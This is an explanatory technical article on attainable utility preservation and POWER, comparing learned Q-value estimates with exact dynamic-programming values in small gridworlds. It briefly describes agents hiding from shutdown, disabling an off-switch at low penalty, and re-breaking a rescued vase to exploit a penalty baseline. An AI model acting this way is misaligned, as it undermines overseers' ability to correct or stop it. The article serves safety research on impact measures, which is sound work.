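# Comparing learned and exact estimates of an agent's attainable utility in small environments

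## What is attainable-utility power, and why does an error in estimating it matter?

Attainable utility is the highest expected reward that an agent could collect from its current state, for a given goal. Several proposals in AI safety use it to limit side effects by penalizing the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue goals other than its own. The agent usually has to learn attainable utilities from experience, and its estimates can be wrong. In very small simulated worlds, a programmer can also compute the exact values and measure the error.

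A robot is in a small room with a crate between it and its goal. The fastest route pushes the crate down into a corner, where the robot can never get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the crate sideways, and from there the robot can push it back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents this case as a grid puzzle modelled on the game Sokoban. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts another 10 if the crate ends up in a corner. According to the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route earns 45 visible points but only 35 on the hidden score, while the detour earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the visible points will push the crate into the corner to gain two points.

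One remedy is to penalize the robot for losing abilities, so that the designer doesn't have to specify that crates in corners are bad. Once the crate is in the corner, the robot can no longer do anything that needs the crate elsewhere, and a large enough penalty for that loss outweighs the two points.

### From values to a penalty

The standard formal description of such a puzzle is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (every arrangement of robot and crate), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away counts for about two-thirds as much as the same reward now.

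A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward. The attainable utility of state s for a reward function R is the optimal value, V_R(s), which is this sum under the best possible policy for R. The Q-function, Q_R(s, a), gives the expected discounted sum for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and then acts optimally for R.

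Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty from these parts and called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Besides the main reward R, the designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent does not pursue them; they serve only to measure its abilities. The designer also needs a no-op, written ∅, which is the action of doing nothing. With Q_i for the Q-function of the i-th auxiliary reward, the penalty is

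PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes a reward with the penalty taken off:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how much the penalty weighs. SCALE has to be positive, and it removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards: multiply all of them by ten and the ratio stays the same. (Adding a constant to them does change the ratio, since this raises SCALE and leaves PENALTY alone. Designers who want to avoid that can divide by the penalty of some mild action instead.)

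Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crate example has two auxiliary functions, with values of 6 and 4 after the no-op, so SCALE is 10. Pushing the crate into the corner cuts the first value to 1 and leaves the second at 4, for a penalty of 5. Pushing it sideways cuts the first value only to 5, for a penalty of 1. Dividing by SCALE and multiplying by λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, gives scaled penalties of 0.335 for the corner and 0.067 for the sideways push. If the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, the detour's two extra steps reduce the goal's discounted value by less than 0.01, so the robot goes round.

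The auxiliary functions can have nothing to do with crates. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and five were enough to produce the careful behavior in their gridworlds. The hope, as Turner (2022) states in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. That depends on the values of different goals rising and falling together, which must be tested and will vary with the environment.

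The penalty compares each action with the no-op, which is doing nothing at that step. If it compared with the starting state instead, the agent would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock, and would have a reason to stop them. Comparing with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted creates a different problem. In one test case, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue, so it does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Making a new comparison with the no-op at each step avoids both problems and always gives doing nothing a penalty of zero.

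### Why gains count as well as losses

The bars in the formula mark an absolute value, so the formula penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as less able. Penalizing gains looks like a mistake at first, because it isn't obvious why anyone would object to the agent getting better at things.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding correction. Suppose the agent predicts that its designers are about to switch it off. After shutdown it can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility for almost every goal falls to zero. Hiding from the designers keeps those values high. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

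Turner makes the point more generally in an earlier essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent that spends most of its resources on one goal has less left for the others, so its attainable utility for them drops. An agent that invents a powerful, widely applicable algorithm raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. Both actions have large effects on the world, and the second may be more worrying.

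A penalty on losses alone does exist. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how easily the agent can get to each state of the environment. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps it takes; a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is then the average drop, over all states, compared with the baseline state:

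(1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(current, y), 0).

The crate example shows why the penalty averages over all states instead of depending only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. After pushing the crate sideways, the robot can push it back, but the robot then ends up on the wrong side of the crate, so even the careful route makes the exact earlier arrangement unreachable. A yes-or-no test would therefore penalize both routes equally. The average penalizes the corner route more, because a crate in the corner makes every state with the crate elsewhere unreachable.

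Krakovna and colleagues also point out that AUP generalizes their measure under certain conditions. To recover it, a designer gives each state its own auxiliary reward function, which returns 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. With either measure, the designer can choose to count only losses or all changes.

### POWER, a property of states

The AUP penalty belongs to an action. A related quantity belongs to a state, and much of the theoretical literature on power-seeking uses it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state as its average optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions, with two adjustments:

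POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, where the values themselves grow without limit. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

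An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Comparing an action with the no-op by POWER gives a different result from the AUP penalty, because POWER averages over goals and so lets gains and losses cancel. An action that raises attainable utility by 5 for one goal and lowers it by 5 for another leaves the average unchanged but has an AUP penalty of 10. A sum of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute value of their sum, so a low exact penalty guarantees that the agent's average attainable utility over the auxiliary set has barely changed. A low estimate of the penalty does not guarantee this, because the estimate may be wrong.

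POWER also depends on D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more broadly that, for agents that maximize expected utility in finite decision trees, no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In the proof, one option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the rest equally likely. The other lets it make a single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that dislikes only one of them can expect a utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one of them can expect 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second, so neither option simply gives more power.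 Tarsney allows that the problem matters less for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any of them.

An exact value is exact only for the chosen auxiliary functions or distribution. A comparison of learned and exact values must therefore use the same choice for both, and it cannot show that the choice was good.

### What goes wrong when the values are learned

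All of these definitions use optimal values, which an agent in a new environment does not have. The agent in *Conservative Agency* learns its auxiliary Q-functions from the same experience it uses to learn the task, and it computes the penalty from its current estimates. Turner's blog post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* presents learning these functions as the natural next step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), however, lists the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions first among three key limitations of the original method.

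The penalty gap puts a number on the problem. For one state and one action,

penalty gap(s, a) = learned PENALTY(s, a) − exact PENALTY(s, a).

A negative gap is an underestimate: the action changes the agent's abilities more than the agent's own figures show. To return to the invented numbers, suppose the robot has not yet learned how final a corner is, and it puts the first auxiliary value after the corner push at 4 instead of 1. The learned penalty is then 2, the exact penalty is 5, and the gap is −3. The robot still takes the detour, because 2 is more than the sideways push costs. If its estimate were 5.5, the learned penalty would be 0.5 and the gap −4.5, and it would wedge the crate in the corner. So an underestimate does harm only if it is large enough to change the order of the options. (SCALE comes from learned values as well. If it is too high, the agent pays too little even where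 the gap is zero.)

The convergence proof in *Conservative Agency* bounds the gap between the learned and exact penalties. If every auxiliary Q-value is within some error e of its true value, then with n auxiliary functions the gap is at most 2ne in either direction, because each term of the penalty contains two estimates. As Q-learning converges, e and the gap both go to zero. Before then, even a small percentage error can matter. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, a single value can be as high as 250, while a step that the agent can undo in one move changes it by at most 1. A one percent error in a value near 250 is therefore larger than the effect of such a step. Irreversible actions can have much larger effects, which makes them easier to detect if the agent has learned something about what follows them.

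An agent may not know how to reach every outcome available to it. An appendix to the POWER paper by Turner and colleagues describes an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. One branch leads to two final states that are easy to find. The other leads to one that is easy to find and two more that can each be reached by only one action. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly miss those two actions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first branch has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 3/4. Counting only what the agent knows how to do, the second branch scores 1/2, so the agent would wrongly rank it below the first. In this example, ignorance can only make a branch look worse than it is, because the calculation uses the true value of a policy the agent knows. A learned Q-value is an estimate, so it can be too high or too low.

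The penalty gap does not cover every way a penalty can fail. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, they calculate a penalty of only 1, because after one step of doing nothing the agent could still disable it. Comparing against actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default discount. This fault is in the penalty's definition, so an agent with exact values would have it too, even though its penalty gap would be zero.

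Estimation errors matter because the agent chooses its actions partly by their learned penalties. If two actions have the same prospects for the task and the same exact penalty, the agent will take the one with the lower learned penalty, which is the one with the lower gap. Even if the errors average out to zero over all actions, the lowest of several noisy penalties will on average be too low. Further training may correct an underestimate, because an agent that keeps returning to an action collects more data about it.

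A bound on the average error would therefore not be enough for a safety guarantee. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026), Nayebi includes a one-step variant of the AUP penalty in an agent's utility function and proves a limit on how often the agent violates its safety conditions in a single round. The proof assumes a cap on the error of the learned utility in every possible history, including those the agent would reach only by exploiting that error. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fully measured whether learned penalties stay that close to the exact ones in the states a penalized agent actually reaches.

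## How are the exact values computed, and how exact are they?

Dynamic programming computes exact attainable utilities by working out each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This requires the complete transition function, which a learning agent does not have. The programmer of a deterministic gridworld can tabulate this function by running the simulator one step from every state with every action.

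### Value iteration, sweep by sweep

A simple and common method is value iteration. For a single auxiliary reward function R, it starts by giving every state a value of zero. A sweep then goes through all the states, looks one step ahead along each action, and replaces the state's value with the best result:

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) · V_k(s′) ]

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and k is the sweep number. The textbook chapter *Exact Solution Methods* explains that repeating this step converges to the optimal values from any bounded starting guess.

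In a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, the agent can step left, step right or stay. The auxiliary reward is 1 for each step in C and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The first sweep sets C's value to its reward, 1. The second sets B's value to 0.9 times C's value from the first sweep, and the third sets A's value to 0.9 times B's value from the second.

| After sweep | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
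| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

A one-step lookahead converts these values into Q-values. For an agent in B, staying has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and stepping left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the exact penalty for stepping left is the difference, 0.81.

For n auxiliary functions, the programmer runs the same procedure for each and adds up the absolute differences. If every action could lead to every state, a sweep would take about n · |S|² · |A| operations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In a deterministic gridworld, each action leads to only one state, so a sweep takes only about n · |S| · |A| operations.

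### When to stop

The values get closer to the exact ones with every sweep but may never reach them. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as stopping once no state's value changes by more than a small tolerance ε between sweeps.

The tolerance is not the error. The largest change shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each sweep, so all the changes still to come add up to at most

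γε + γ²ε + γ³ε + … = γε/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.996, the default in *Conservative Agency*, γ/(1 − γ) is 249. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore permits an error of about 0.25 in each value. That is large compared with the effect of an easily undone move, which is at most 1.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which compares several objectives for planning agents, uses a loose tolerance of 0.01 with γ = 0.99 and usually stops after about 250 sweeps. The bound then permits an error of up to 0.99. The actual error may be much smaller, and the paper may not need more precision, but a study of small penalty gaps would.

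It is safer to choose the acceptable error first and derive the tolerance from it. A lemma in *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* (2020) implies that the error is below e once the largest change in a sweep is below e(1 − γ)/γ. An error of 0.001 at γ = 0.996 therefore requires a tolerance of about 0.000004. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the values start at zero, the change in sweep k is at most γ^(k−1), so about 3,100 sweeps are always enough. A tolerance of 0.001 would take at most about 1,725 sweeps.

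The bound often overstates the error in penalties, which depend only on differences between values. The lecture notes *MDP algorithms* give a tighter pair of limits. Let m and M be the smallest and largest changes in any state's value during the last sweep. Every exact value then lies between V_k(s) + γm/(1 − γ) and V_k(s) + γM/(1 − γ). If all the values rise by the same amount, m equals M, so the two limits coincide and give the exact values. In the corridor, all three values rise by 0.81 in the third sweep, and adding 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 to each gives 8.1, 9 and 10. The penalty for stepping left is already correct after three sweeps, although the values are still far too low.

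Irreversible actions are different, because stopping the solver too soon makes their exact penalty too small. Suppose that B also has a pit beside it, with no reward and no way out. The pit's value stays at zero while B's keeps rising, so stopping early understates the loss from falling in. The penalty is meant to catch this kind of action, and an exact penalty that is too small could hide an underestimate in the learned one. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a lost reward near 1 per step, the shortfall is only about 0.1% of the loss, but a much looser tolerance would be a problem.

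Policy iteration doesn't require choosing a tolerance. It starts with any policy, solves a system of linear equations for that policy's values, switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. A finite environment has finitely many policies, and each round improves on the last, so the method ends with the exact values, up to rounding error. Solving the equations directly takes time proportional to |S|³, which is fast for 600 states but slow for tens of thousands, unless the solver exploits the many transitions that have probability zero.

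All of this gets harder as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because γ/(1 − γ) grows without limit. Granzotto and colleagues derive error bounds that stay finite even at γ = 1, but only for deterministic systems that meet further conditions on their costs and dynamics.

### What makes an environment small enough

A state has to record everything that affects what can happen next. In a room with 25 open cells, a robot can be in any of the 25 and a crate in any of the remaining 24, which gives 600 states. Adding a second, identical crate raises the count to 25 × (24 × 23)/2 = 6,900. If the two crates differ in a way that an auxiliary reward depends on, the count is 13,800. Three identical crates give 50,600 states, and five give just over a million. Some of these states may be unreachable from the start, and the solver can skip them.

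With one crate, five actions and 30 auxiliary functions, a sweep performs 90,000 one-step calculations. Even 3,100 sweeps require only about 280 million, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly.

Memory can run out sooner than time. A full table of transition probabilities for two crates has 6,900² × 5 entries, which take about 1.9 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and a table for three crates would take about 100 gigabytes. Storing only the one state each action leads to reduces the three-crate table to 253,000 entries, but an exact method has still run out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes.

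Larger machines raise the limit. *madupite* (2025) presents a solver that runs on a computing cluster and is designed for problems with more than a million states. *Inside madupite* (2025) benchmarks the solver on problems from epidemiology and classical control, and reports that it can find exact solutions for models that are too large for a laptop's memory and have discount factors close to 1. But five crates in a room with 100 open cells give about 7 billion states. Exact comparison will probably remain limited to environments with few movable objects, known rules and a modest number of auxiliary functions.

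### Solving the same problem as the learner

A solver can be accurate to many decimal places and still be the wrong standard if it solves a different problem from the one the agent is learning to solve. The resulting gap would look like a learning error. The discount factor is the easiest setting to check. Lowering γ from 0.996 to 0.99 lowers the maximum possible value from 250 to 100, so even a small mismatch in γ would produce a gap much larger than the errors of interest.

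The exact values depend just as much on how an episode ends. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, and every auxiliary value is zero from then on. The penalty for finishing the task therefore equals SCALE, and the reward for reaching the goal drops from 1 to 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. This is why their agents never finish when λ is above 1. A solver that let the agent stay on the goal cell and keep collecting auxiliary rewards would treat the same move as an ordinary step.

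Their episodes also end after 20 steps, and the agent does not observe the time step. At γ = 0.996, an auxiliary reward of at most 1 per step can total at most 19.3 over 20 steps, compared with 250 with no time limit. The experimenter has to decide which of these values the learner should estimate.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two purposes of a time limit. The limit may only make training convenient, while the agent's real task continues indefinitely. In that case, the learner should include the value of the next state in its update even when time runs out, and the exact solver should ignore the limit. Alternatively, the limit may be part of the task. The state should then include the time remaining, which increases the number of states in the one-crate room from 600 to 12,000. The solver works backwards from the last step and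 finishes after 20 sweeps with no stopping error.

A learner's value estimates can be wrong when the time limit is part of the task and the learner cannot observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on a grid where one corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts three steps. The agent sees the same cell sometimes with time left and sometimes without, and it averages over the two cases. According to their formula for the values the agent converges to, a cell four moves from the 50-point corner gets about 12 points of value from that corner, although no agent could reach it in three steps. Because the error is in the converged values, more training would not remove it.

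An exact solver can also compute values for the states the agent observes, but only if it is given the agent's exploration policy. As Pardo and colleagues point out, an agent that stays in its starting cell for a whole episode of T steps sees the episode end there with probability 1/T per step. An agent that always leaves immediately never sees it end there. The observed state therefore has no single exact value, and a study should report whether it solved for the full state or for the observed one under a particular exploration policy. *Conservative Agency* prints an update rule that makes no exception for the time limit, so anyone comparing exact values with that learner would have to check how the code treats the last step.

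The exact and learned estimates must also use the same no-op comparison. The version of AUP that learns without a model compares the agent's action with the no-op after a single step. The planning versions have the agent do nothing after either action until step 9, then compare the auxiliary values. Only this longer rollout captures the delayed effect of disabling the off-switch. If the environment is random, the experimenter must also specify whether the penalty is the average absolute difference or the absolute difference of the averages, since the first can be much larger.

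The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* had perfect models of their environments, but they took their auxiliary Q-values from the model-free learner, so their penalties were not exact. Their results can show the effect of a longer rollout, but they can't serve as an exact baseline.

### Computing POWER

The AUP penalty uses a finite list of reward functions, and a solver can work through all of them. POWER averages over a whole distribution, usually with infinitely many. In very small environments the average has a formula. Turner and colleagues give one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for a state where the agent can either stay forever or step to a neighboring state that it must leave again at once. Let x be the reward of the first state and y that of its neighbor, both uniform between 0 and 1. Staying earns x per step. Alternating earns a discounted average of (y + γx)/(1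 + γ). The better of the two is (γx + max(x, y))/(1 + γ), and since the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3,

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1, because the agent can visit the neighbor only every other step.

In a gridworld where the agent can stay in any cell and get from any cell to any other, POWER has simple formulas for γ close to 0 and γ close to 1, which are useful for testing code. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, and a cell with k possible next cells (itself included) has a POWER of k/(k + 1). On a 3×3 grid, that gives 5/6 for the center and 3/4 for a corner. When γ is close to 1, travel time hardly matters, and the POWER of every cell in an N-cell grid approaches N/(N + 1), or 0.9 on the 3×3 grid.

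In between, researchers estimate the average from a sample. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, and the posts that led up to it, drew a reward between 0 and 1 for each cell, solved the resulting problem by value iteration, and averaged the values over many such draws. On a 3×3 grid, the center had more POWER than the corners. In a maze of 31 cells with γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, wherever in the maze these were. As they raised γ to 0.99, high POWER concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. The same pattern appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells. (Placing a second agent in the maze gives 31 × 31 = 961 states, or 930 if the two may not share a cell.)

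The finding makes sense, since an agent with a long horizon gains from being close to everything, while an agent with a short one gains only from its immediate options. But it describes only how cells compare with one another. Harris and Suo colored each map from its own lowest value to its own highest, and the difference between those values can become very small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. One central junction in the maze is at most seven steps from every other cell, so its POWER differs from that of any other cell by at most 0.07.

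Absolute POWER increases with the planning horizon in Harris and Suo's gridworlds, where the agent can stay in any cell. They also remark that it always increases, but the formula whose value falls from 2/3 to 7/12 is a counterexample.

The stopping tolerance is less of a concern for POWER than for the AUP penalty. The definition of POWER multiplies values by (1 − γ)/γ, which cancels the factor in the stopping bound, so a tolerance of ε leaves an error of at most ε. Sampling error is important because the differences between cells are small, and it remains even if the solver is perfect. It shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. For a dead end that the agent can never leave, a single uniform draw has a standard deviation of 0.29, and an average over 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.009. That is nearly as large as the greatest possible difference between neighboring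 cells at γ = 0.99.

Using the same sampled reward functions for every cell solves most of this problem. The limit of 1 − γ applies to each reward function separately, so the difference between two neighbors varies by no more than 0.01 either way, and its standard error after 1,000 draws is at most about 0.0003. Sharing reward functions also helps when comparing learned and exact POWER. If the learner and the solver use different random reward functions, part of the gap between them comes from chance differences between the two samples. Using the same functions for both removes that part, and the only sampling error left is in how well the measured gap represents the gap over the whole distribution.

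## Where do errors in the learned values come from, and which ones make the penalty too small?

Q-learning lets an agent estimate attainable utilities from experience, without the transition function that an exact solver needs. The agent keeps a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward function. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it changes one entry in each table:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α [ R_i(s, a) + γ max_{a′} Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ]

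The target is R_i(s, a) + γ max_{a′} Q_i(s′, a′), the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next action currently estimated to be best. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. At α = 1, the target replaces the old entry.

The rule resembles value iteration, but the agent updates only the entry for the action it just took, and it uses the one next state it observed instead of averaging over all possible next states. The agent also computes the target partly from its own estimates, a method called bootstrapping, so errors in those estimates pass into the new entry.

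### Too few visits, and where the table starts

Table entries are slow to reflect rewards far in the future. Suppose the agent can stay in a cell and collect an auxiliary reward of 1 at every step, so that at γ = 0.996 the exact value of staying is 250. If the table starts at zero and α is 1, the entry is 1 after the first update and 1.996 after the second. After k updates it is 250 × 0.996^k too low. The agent has to stay 173 times before the entry reaches half its exact value. Even after 1,000 updates the entry is about 4.5 too low, which is more than the effect of an easily undone move.

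The README for the AUP code, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, describes a variant of the conveyor-belt world with more states, where the auxiliary values take longer to converge. In this variant, an agent penalized relative to the starting state is expected to interfere with events already under way, but it does so only if it trains for longer than the default 4,000 episodes. With the default training, the badly designed penalty looks harmless because the values are undertrained.

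An entry's starting value affects the estimate until experience overwrites it. Zeros are too low if all the auxiliary rewards are positive. Some designers start with very large values to make an agent try everything, and these values are too high.

If the environment is random, chance outcomes add another error. With α = 1, each update replaces the entry with a target based only on the latest outcome, so the entries never settle. A learning rate that shrinks with each visit averages out the randomness.

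### Taking the best of several noisy estimates

The maximum in the target turns random errors into a systematic one. If several actions are equally good and the agent's estimates of them are noisy, the highest estimate is probably one that is too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect. Suppose the next state offers n equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error, uniform between −u and +u. The target is then too high on average by

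γu(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, that is about two-thirds of u. If one action is better than all the others by more than 2u, its estimate is always the highest and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large biases in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and small biases in games, where few moves are good.

They tested this on a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle to a goal worth 1. With their most successful method of approximating the Q-function, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the less successful methods, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no exact value could be above 1. The default discount factor in *Conservative Agency* is 0.996, which is in the range where the robot failed. But that paper's agents store their values in tables, which have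 no approximation noise and, in a deterministic world, no sampling noise.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by training two Q-functions separately. One picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in one does not carry over to the other. Double DQN, a common version for neural networks, trains only one Q-function directly. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN's two estimates stay correlated and that overestimation persists. The paper's algorithm, which trains both Q-functions, overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

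Neural networks may also overestimate because of a feedback loop described in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The loop occurs in networks that process all states through shared layers but have a separate output for each action. A positive reward raises the estimate for an action in one state and, through the shared layers, in the similar state that follows. The maximum then tends to select the same action again, which raises the target further. If the agent keeps replaying a single transition with reward r, the inflated value can climb as high as r/(1 − γ).

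As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best-looking next action in the Atari game *Alien* was the one the agent had just taken, and the count stayed high throughout training. This fits their account, but repeating an action is sometimes the right choice, and the count can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The loop needs positive rewards, and AUP's random auxiliary rewards are positive at practically every step, so one conjecture is that a network-based AUP agent could be especially prone to it.

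### Limited networks and long chains of estimates

Unlike a table, a network of fixed size can't represent every set of values. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) shows that this causes an error unrelated to noise. The target takes the maximum over actions in each state separately, even if no single setting of the network's parameters would select all the maximizing actions. The target can then include a value that no policy available to the agent could achieve.

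An example from Lu and colleagues has four states and a simple linear approximator. The best policy overall is worth 2, but the approximator cannot represent it. The best policy it can represent is worth 0.5, and Q-learning settles on one worth 0.3. The learned values interfere with each other during training, because raising one undermines the reason for raising it. Lu and colleagues find that the error can go in either direction and that more training data does not remove it.

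Bootstrapping then carries errors from state to state. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) restates a standard bound on the result. If every round of learning leaves an error of at most δ in each entry, the final values are off by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 250δ at γ = 0.996.

A learner can have large errors even when its training loss is very low, because the loss measures only how far each entry is from its own target, and both can be wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of an owner deciding when to replace an engine. The policy replaces it at high mileage, but the training data contain no example of this. The learned values match their targets exactly on all the data, yet the value of keeping a low-mileage engine is 13.53 instead of 5.34. This happens because nothing in the data determines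 the value of replacing the engine, and the other values have adjusted to fit an incorrect one.

This is a serious problem for a penalty on irreversible actions. If the agent has rarely seen what follows such an action, a small loss on its training data is weak evidence that the penalty is right.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that small errors at each step can leave early states badly misvalued even when the loss is small. A learner can shorten the chain of estimates by adding up several steps of actual reward before using one, but if the recorded actions were poor, their rewards understate what the agent could have achieved. Xu and colleagues address this by automatically balancing one-step and multi-step targets. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and adds a training penalty when estimates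 far apart in time are inconsistent with each other. This method improved on both one-step and multi-step learning in simulated locomotion and manipulation, but the training penalty introduces its own bias in random environments.

### Separating the sources of error

These errors occur together in an ordinary training run, so the final error alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Fu and colleagues separated them by starting with an exact calculation and replacing one part at a time with its learned counterpart. They used eight environments small enough to solve exactly. Four were gridworlds of 16 × 16 or 64 × 64 cells. The others were a cliff walk, a pendulum, a car on a hill and a random graph with 256 states.

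Their basic method, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), computes targets and fits a neural network to them, then repeats the process. They ran three versions:

- Exact-FQI uses the true transition function and computes a target for every state and action, so there is no sampling error.
- Sampled-FQI estimates the targets from a limited number of transitions.
- Replay-FQI also stores past transitions and reuses them, which makes it very similar to DQN, the standard deep Q-learning algorithm.

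Fu and colleagues used Exact-FQI to measure two distances from the exact Q-function. The projection error is the distance when they fit the network directly to the exact values, and the total error is the distance after the network learns by bootstrapping. If the total error is larger, the difference comes from the learning process, since the network could have represented values closer to the exact ones.

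Small networks often had a large excess. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network must be able to represent all the intermediate Q-functions as well as the solution. Larger networks had a smaller excess and earned higher returns. Runaway growth was rare, with values diverging in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks. However, values counted as divergent only if the largest Q-value was more than ten times a reference value, and an error far below that threshold could still ruin a penalty.

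Sampling error mattered too. More samples gave better results, and too many training steps per sample led to overfitting. Larger networks still did better overall, because the bias of small ones did more harm than the overfitting. With all the sources of error present, the best sampling method tested on networks with two layers of 64 units earned an average of 51% of the optimal return in environments that an exact method can solve completely.

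*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) also compares learned Q-values with exact ones, on a task with a long horizon. One-step learning built up large errors, and tuning its settings did not fix them. The economics survey notes that larger networks diverge more often than smaller ones, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues' results suggest. Exact-FQI trains on every state and action, so its results may not carry over to learners that see only part of the environment. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) derives a bound for FQI that combines errors from the network's limits, the sample and imperfect optimization. The bound multiplies these errors by a factor that grows when the training data cover the relevant states poorly, and by another that grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

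For AUP, the method of Fu and colleagues' experiments is more useful than the results. They measured the largest absolute error, which does not show whether values were too high or too low, and they left overestimation bias to future work. They also studied one reward function at a time, whereas a penalty depends on differences between values.

### From value errors to penalty errors

For one auxiliary function, let d be the true change, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅). Let η be the error in the action's value minus the error in the no-op's value. The exact penalty is |d| and the learned penalty is |d + η|. The learned penalty is too small exactly when η has the opposite sign to d and |η| < 2|d|.

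The results below follow from this by algebra. They are not measurements.

**Shared errors cancel.** If the agent overvalues the action and the no-op by the same amount, η is zero and the penalty is right. This may happen often with moves the agent can easily undo, because the same later states determine both values. An irreversible action leads to states that the no-op does not, so there is less reason to expect its errors to cancel.

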